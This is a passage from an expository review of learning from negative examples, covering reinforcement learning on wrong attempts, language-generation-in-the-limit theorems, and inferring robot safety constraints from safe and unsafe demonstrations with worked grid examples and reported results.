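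Zhu and colleagues measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on how varied the attempts are. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only correct attempts raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k for k above 8. Training it on only wrong attempts raised Pass@1 about as much as standard methods that use both kinds, and Pass@256 was at least as high as before training.

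The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. The copy that learned from wrong attempts solved 94.0 percent of one set of test problems on the first attempt and 98.0 percent within 64 attempts. A standard method that learns from both correct and wrong attempts reached 93.9 and 98.2 percent. The copy that learned from correct attempts did significantly worse on these problems than the untrained model.

The training formula helps explain the difference. Suppose a model is choosing its next word and gives option A a probability of 0.6, option B 0.3 and option C 0.1. A and B both lead to correct solutions, and C doesn't. The model picks a word, and training changes the score behind each option in these proportions:

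| Option | Model picks A and training rewards it | Model picks C and training penalizes it |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.24 | +0.06 |
| B (correct) | −0.18 | +0.03 |
| C (wrong) | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Rewarding A lowers B's score three times as much as C's, although B is also correct. Penalizing C raises A and B in proportion to the probabilities they already had. This preserves variety, but it would also raise any other wrong option, so it works best when most of the options the model already favours are right. Zhu and colleagues describe this as refining the model's existing knowledge. They got their best overall results by using both correct and wrong attempts and giving extra weight to the wrong ones.

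*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that other researchers have also found that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. The choice of negative example matters too, as with Winston's near misses. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a model specifically to write plausible wrong solutions.

The experiment's results resemble the conflict between validity and breadth, but they don't test the theorems. Both copies had already learned from a large body of writing, and both relied on a program that checked whether answers were correct. Also, pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, not how many of the valid solutions it can produce.

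### Errors that never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition allows only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues let errors continue forever, provided they make up no more than a given share of the outputs in the long run. Learners don't need this allowance for countable lists, but they do for some larger classes. For every error rate above zero, there is a class from which a learner can generate at that rate but no lower. There is also a class for which an adversary can prevent any given learner from producing any valid items.

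An error rate can be misleading when a learner repeats itself. Suppose it outputs each valid item 99 times and each invalid item once, and produces equally many distinct items of each kind. Its error rate is 1 percent, but half of its distinct outputs are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study learners that are not allowed to repeat an output, and find the same kind of hierarchy.

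Tolerating errors can also help when the examples never cover the whole target. If the examples only ever include 10 percent of it, Kleinberg and Wei guarantee 5 percent coverage for a learner that eventually stops making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) raises the guarantee to 90 percent by allowing errors that never stop but become ever rarer. For example, a learner that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in the first million steps, and its error rate falls towards zero. This trade-off may suit a system that suggests recipes, but it is a poor choice where a single error can kill somebody.

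In these theorems, an output is valid if it belongs to the same set as the examples, so a valid output can still be harmful. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) defines safe versions of identification and generation, and proves that safe identification is impossible in its model. Safety can be harder to achieve than validity. Suppose the examples are numbered sentences, some of them harmful, with no labels to show which. If the harmful ones are either all the odd-numbered sentences or all the even-numbered ones, the learner sees the same text in both cases, so any sentence it outputs is harmful in one of them.

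### Time, noise and prompts

The 2024 theorem does not limit how many examples a generator may need before all its outputs are valid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, when examples are random, the probability of an invalid output can fall exponentially for every countable list, but, as with identification, an exponential rate can still be very slow. Arenas and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, found that the number of examples needed is infeasibly large even for the regular languages. The same is true of Angluin's pattern languages, which are identifiable in the limit. The 2024 theorem also does not account for computing time. After a million examples, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm must compare a million hypotheses.

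The theorem also assumes that every example is valid and that the target is on the list. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop both assumptions and let the examples come from any distribution. They prove that every learner then almost always fails on some distribution, at infinitely many sample sizes. For a finite list, exponential rates are possible again if the examples can include every member of at least one hypothesis, whatever else they include. But an output counts as valid here if it could have appeared among the examples, so if one demonstrator in a thousand runs red lights, running red lights is valid.

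Generation is harder when the learner must complete a given prompt, because it has much less freedom to choose its output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to this setting, provided that every hypothesis allows infinitely many completions of the prompt. But a fixed number of examples is no longer enough, even with two hypotheses. In their example, both hypotheses permit every string that starts with *a*. Among strings that start with *b*, one hypothesis permits only those of odd length and the other only those of even length. An adversary can show any number of strings that start with *a* and then ask for one that starts with *b*, and the learner must guess whether its length should be odd or even.

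A self-driving car is in this position whenever it encounters a situation that its demonstrations didn't include. It can't respond with a manoeuvre that would have been safe somewhere else.

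## Inferring unsafe behaviour from safe demonstrations

A self-driving car can't choose the situations it gets into, so it needs some idea of the safety constraint it must respect. Often the only evidence is a set of recordings of careful people. Each recording is a trajectory, the sequence of states a demonstrator passed through and the actions taken there. The demonstrators all respected the same unwritten constraint, so the recordings contain no violations. They are consistent with a constraint that forbids nothing, one that forbids everything not shown, and many in between.

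Most methods narrow this range by considering what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose a driver misses a motorway exit and carries on for 20 km to the next one, when reversing 100 metres would have been enough. If the driver was trying to arrive soon, this is good evidence that reversing is forbidden, even though nobody in the recordings reverses. If the learner knows the goal, and the demonstrator reaches it as efficiently as the constraint allows, any more efficient way must break the constraint. The learner can work out these more efficient alternatives and use them as negative examples. Unlike the size principle, the goal gives the learner a reason to expect the missing action if it were permitted.

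### A detour on a small grid

Suppose a robot has to get from A2 to C2 on the grid below. Each step sideways, up or down costs 1. The demonstrator takes the path A2, A1, B1, C1, C2, which costs 4.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | Start | Forbidden | Goal |
| 3 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The only shorter route is A2, B2, C2, which takes 2 moves. The demonstrator stood on A2 and C2, so both are permitted, and B2 must be forbidden. Every route through row 3 takes at least 4 moves, so the demonstrator had nothing to gain by using one, and the recording gives no evidence about whether the cells in that row are forbidden. The safe route alone leaves four cells unvisited, and therefore 16 possible sets of forbidden cells. Adding B2 as an inferred negative example reduces these to eight.

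On a wider grid with the goal at D2, the direct route crosses both B2 and C2, so a detour shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. A learner that concludes only C2 is forbidden, when only B2 is, makes both kinds of error. A second detour, on a trip from A2 to C2, would show that B2 is forbidden, because C2 must be permitted if it is the destination.

### How far inferred negatives can go

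Chou and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 for constraints that several tasks share. In one example, a robot that can move horizontally, vertically or diagonally crosses a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe routes | Sets that also fit the inferred negatives |
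|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. More demonstrations can't distinguish between them, because no task on this grid has a better route through just one of those cells.

For a robot that moves freely, infinitely many trajectories are more efficient than the demonstrated one, so the program samples them at random and discards any that the robot couldn't physically follow. A long alternative is weak evidence, like any negative example that differs from the positive ones in many respects. The program therefore also makes alternatives by changing only short pieces of a demonstration. If only one point moves to an unvisited cell, that cell must be forbidden, as with Winston's near misses.

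The program tests whether a cell is certainly forbidden by assuming it is safe and checking whether any hypothesis still fits. If none does, the cell is forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that all such cells lie within one step of the edge of the forbidden region. To be sure that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective and contains no other state that could be forbidden. But a robot can't get deep into the region without first landing somewhere nearer the edge, and that earlier state could be what makes the trajectory unsafe.

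A learner may not need to know the interior of an unsafe region if it knows the whole outer layer, because a robot that moves like the demonstrator can't cross that layer without landing in it. A robot with a longer stride could step over it. The inferred layer is also often incomplete. If the goal is to keep the route short, for example, a straight-line demonstration yields no negative examples because no shorter route exists.

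A learner can infer more if it knows the constraint's shape. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) classifies a state as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it, and as unsure otherwise. If the forbidden region is a union of boxes, these guarantees require an upper limit on the number of boxes. The data can't provide that limit, just as they can't provide the limit on rules in Shinohara's logic programs, and setting it high can leave most states classified as unsure.

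### Weighing routes by probability

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry, 2019) allows for imperfect demonstrators. In its model, demonstrators are exponentially more likely to take higher-reward routes, but they don't always take the best one. The learner looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

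Suppose the small grid has only three routes: through B2 at a cost of 2, over the top at 4, and round the bottom at 4. The demonstrator takes each permitted route with probability proportional to e^(−cost). If nothing is forbidden, the demonstrator goes over the top 11 percent of the time. If B2 is forbidden, this rises to 50 percent, so a single trip over the top is evidence that B2 is forbidden, with a likelihood ratio of 4.7 to 1.

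But if row 3 is forbidden too, the demonstrator always goes over the top. That doubles the probability of the recording again, and ten such trips are 1,024 times as probable if row 3 is forbidden as if it is allowed. Unless the method penalises extra prohibitions, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything not shown. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of Scobee and Sastry's method and several others.

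### Several tasks with one constraint

Kim and colleagues' own method is a contest between two programs:

1. The first program finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. The second picks a new constraint, the one that best separates the first program's behaviour from the demonstrator's.
3. The two repeat these steps, and the second program takes all the earlier rounds into account.

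On the small grid, the first program initially goes through B2, and the second forbids B2. The first program may then go around the bottom, and the second can forbid that too, because the demonstrator went over the top. With only one task, nothing prevents this mistake. If a demonstrator on another task drives along row 3, the second program can no longer forbid that row.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The method learned imaginary walls when trained on one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten results didn't work either. When the second program had to find a single constraint for all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right walls.

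They also prove a condition under which the constraint is fully identifiable. The constraint assigns an unknown cost to each state-action pair, and permitted behaviour must have an expected total cost of at most zero. Each demonstrator whose expected total cost is exactly zero provides one equation. To find all the costs, up to an overall scale, the learner needs as many demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. A 5 × 5 grid with four possible moves has 100 pairs, so it needs 100 optimal demonstrators. Each must be able to do better if the constraint is removed, and none may behave like a mixture of the others.

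Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and argue that a learner only needs to know the constraint in places where its tasks might give it a reason to go. If the tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, enough of them guarantee that the learner will be about as safe as the demonstrators on average over new tasks from the same distribution. This is a reasonable standard for a delivery robot that keeps making deliveries, but it gives no assurance about a robot with a new kind of job, which may have a reason to go to places where no demonstrator had a reason to go.

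The inferred constraint may also cover more than the accidents themselves. A car heading for a wall five metres away at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't prevent the crash, so a careful driver avoids that state too. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) reports a proof by Qadri and colleagues that ideal inference recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable. Those states depend on the vehicle, so a constraint inferred from cars with good brakes may be too loose for a loaded lorry.

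### Fencing in the safe data

Some methods draw a boundary around the demonstrated behaviour, so they don't need to know anyone's goal. In a 2023 proposal by David Lindner and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues describe, the learner may only mix behaviours that demonstrators have shown, for example by driving like one person on 30 percent of trips and like another on the rest. If the constraint limits the average amount of some harm, a mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. This is the conservative learner again, with the convex hull as its closure. Kim and colleagues object that it may perform very badly on a new task, since it can only mix behaviours it has seen.

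*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses a decision tree to draw boxes around the safe data. The tree splits the data along one measurement at a time, wherever the data form separate clusters. Everything outside the boxes is forbidden. An advantage is that people can read the result as a list of rules.

A union of boxes isn't always convex, although Baert and colleagues justify the method by stating that it is. In their own example, one box covers horizontal positions from 0.1 to 0.7 and vertical positions from 0.1 to 0.3. The other covers 0.7 to 0.9 horizontally and 0.1 to 0.9 vertically. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are inside the boxes, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is outside both and in the forbidden area. The boxes may still be useful, but the convexity argument doesn't guarantee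 that they are safe.

Baert and colleagues also use the goal at a later stage. After training a robot under the learned rules, they drop the rules it hardly ever tried to break, assuming that a real prohibition would get in the way of earning reward. In the example, this reduces six rules to one.

Other methods create negative examples at the edge of the data. Yang and Sibai describe one that labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, and another that labels as unsafe the states that result from actions the demonstrators would rarely take. If the demonstrators stayed well away from the real boundary, these methods will label safe states as unsafe.

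Training a robot on safe demonstrations doesn't ensure that it stays within the range they cover. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set limits on a robot arm's position at the lowest and highest values in the training data, so every demonstration respected them. Two robot control models fine-tuned on these demonstrations stayed within the limits on only 51 and 23 percent of steps on average. Limits this tight exclude some harmless movements, so not every breach was dangerous. But a system that relies on such limits for safety needs a mechanism to enforce them.

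### A test with safe data only

The most informative recent test of inferred negatives comes from Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program doesn't know in advance how the robot moves, so it first learns a model of this from the demonstrations. It then produces negative examples without anybody having to carry them out:

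1. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and changes the actions at random, in 64 different ways.
2. It predicts where each variant would lead and how much reward the robot could still earn from there.
3. It keeps the variants that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions and trains a neural network to treat them as unsafe.

The estimate of later reward is necessary because a shortcut can increase reward for 24 steps and then lead to a dead end. If the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, every variant the program keeps must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator could have done better by using that variant.

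Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden regions with the real ones in four simulated mazes. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Overlap averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also received 7,000 unlabelled steps that might include violations. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden places, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6 percent in one maze because the robot cut corners.

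They also trained the network on different parts of the evidence, using five simulated walking and running robots. One measure was how often the network gave an unsafe state a higher danger score than a safe one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. A network trained only on the safe demonstrations scored 51 percent on average, so it had learned almost nothing about unfamiliar states. A network trained only on the inferred negatives scored 78 percent but classified every test state as unsafe. The full method, which used both, scored 75 percent and classified roughly the right share of states as safe. It needed the demonstrations to place the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and the inferred negatives to determine which side was unsafe.

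The robots that Zhang and colleagues trained under these constraints broke them 35 to 97 percent less often than robots trained with ICSDICE, but still broke them on 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the robot. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint entirely from safe data, but they also trained the robots' final controllers on a data set that contained violations, which the learned constraint filtered.

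The approach has spread to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random actions and treats any trajectory that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration as a violation.

### When a detour means something else

These inferences depend on the learner being right about what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose B2 is permitted but muddy, and the demonstrator dislikes mud enough to count entering it as 4 moves instead of 1. The direct route then counts as 5 moves and the detour as 4, so the demonstrator takes the detour even though B2 is permitted. A learner that doesn't know about the mud will conclude that B2 is forbidden. A task with a long enough detour could reveal the difference, because a demonstrator who merely dislikes mud would then walk through it.

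Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when the program has to learn the reward as well. For one running robot, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000, even though the program learned to predict rewards accurately. The result depends on how the learned reward changes when the robot acts slightly differently. Violations fell to 51 when the program also learned to match these changes, but it could do this only because the researchers gave it the changes in the true reward. On another robot, violations rose from 15 to 89, then fell to 67 with this extra information.

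Demonstrators may also want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer a shared constraint together with each demonstrator's preferences. This fits real groups better than assuming a single goal, but it gives the learner more ways to explain a detour.

Demonstrators also make mistakes. If a demonstrator's route may cost up to twice as much as the best permitted one, the four-step detour on the small grid proves nothing, since the two-step route might be permitted. In general, if demonstrations may cost up to 1 + δ times the minimum, an alternative to a demonstration of cost c is certainly forbidden only if

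- cost of the alternative < c / (1 + δ)

Chou and colleagues tested their method on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car. They treated alternatives that improved on the demonstration by more than 10 percent as certainly unsafe, and gave smaller improvements a lower probability of being unsafe. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot that was not allowed to go below position −3. In a version where the program only had to find this limit, it put the limit at −2.05, which is much too strict. The demonstrations for that robot fitted the assumption of optimality less well.

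When Kim and colleagues added random errors to the demonstrator's actions, their method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the robot was as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward. In most of these tests, though, the demonstrations come from a program that optimizes the known reward, so the main assumptions hold almost by design. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that no public set of human demonstrations existed for Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated safety tasks.

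Habit is harder to deal with than random error because it doesn't average out. Yang and Sibai assume that the demonstrator follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. They point out that if the demonstrator departs from the controller for any other reason, the learned constraint may forbid safe states the controller would have visited.

Zhang and colleagues checked how many of their inferred negatives were actually safe. Of the variants that the program kept, 92 to 100 percent broke the constraint at some point. But the training raises the average danger score over the whole variant, including any safe states, and for one robot a quarter of the states in these variants were safe.

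Even with known goals and perfect demonstrators, demonstrations from a narrow range of tasks leave gaps in the constraints a learner can infer. Baert and colleagues gave a simulated robot two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal, and applied the constraints learned from each task to the other. The constraints learned from pushing were so strict that the robot's reward for reaching a goal fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Those learned from reaching a goal were too loose for pushing, and the safety cost rose from 26 to 55. A learner can fill some of these gaps if it can choose the start and goal of the next demonstration, as in Qiu and colleagues' method.

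### Adding labelled unsafe demonstrations

Yang and Sibai compared inferred labels with real ones. They trained one safety filter, which overrides a robot's action when necessary, on simulated trajectories labelled by the inferred constraint, and another on the same trajectories with the true labels. The two filters performed comparably in four simulated environments. Inferred negatives can therefore replace labelled ones under good conditions. The conditions here were very good because the demonstrators followed the controller that the learner assumed.

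*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same imitation method with and without labelled bad examples. The learner had one expert trajectory and a large unlabelled collection that mixed poor performances with 30 expert ones. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert level, it averaged 78.8 across 18 data sets. Adding ten trajectories labelled as bad raised the average to 94.1. The largest gain was for a simulated robot hand moving an object, where the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. The "bad" examples were random or mediocre performances, and the scores measure success at the task, not safety.

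Bad examples can also do harm. A simple adaptation of another method averaged only 9.2 when given the same ten bad trajectories, while a related method that didn't use them averaged 32.4. The two methods differ in other ways, so the bad examples may not explain the whole gap, but they could mislead a learner. For example, a recording of a driver who speeds may also show the driver stopping at red lights, and a learner that avoids everything in the recording will avoid stopping too.

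Hoang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the bad examples less weight than the good ones. Let G, B and U be how often a behaviour occurs in the good data, in the bad data, and in the good and unlabelled data combined. The method scores the behaviour as

- log(G/U) − α · log(B/U)

where α is below 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and stopping at red lights is four times as common in both the good and the bad data as in the combined data. Its score is about 0.69, so the learner still favours it. If speeding is four times as common in the bad data but only a quarter as common in the good data, it scores about −2.08. With α equal to 1, stopping at red lights would score zero, and the learner would have no reason to prefer it.

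*UNIQ* (2024) measured safety more directly, using trajectories labelled as bad for breaking a safety limit. In two simulated environments, learning to avoid these trajectories led to fewer violations than copying only the safe demonstrations. This comparison is weaker than the one by Hoang and colleagues because the two approaches are different methods. Avoiding bad trajectories also reduced reward on some tasks. In one button-pressing task, the safety cost was 12, compared with 93 for copying a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour, but the reward fell from 26 to 9.

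The number of labelled examples also matters. As *OSIL* (2026) reduced the number of labelled bad trajectories from 50 to 5 in one simulated environment, performance gradually declined because the remaining trajectories covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour.
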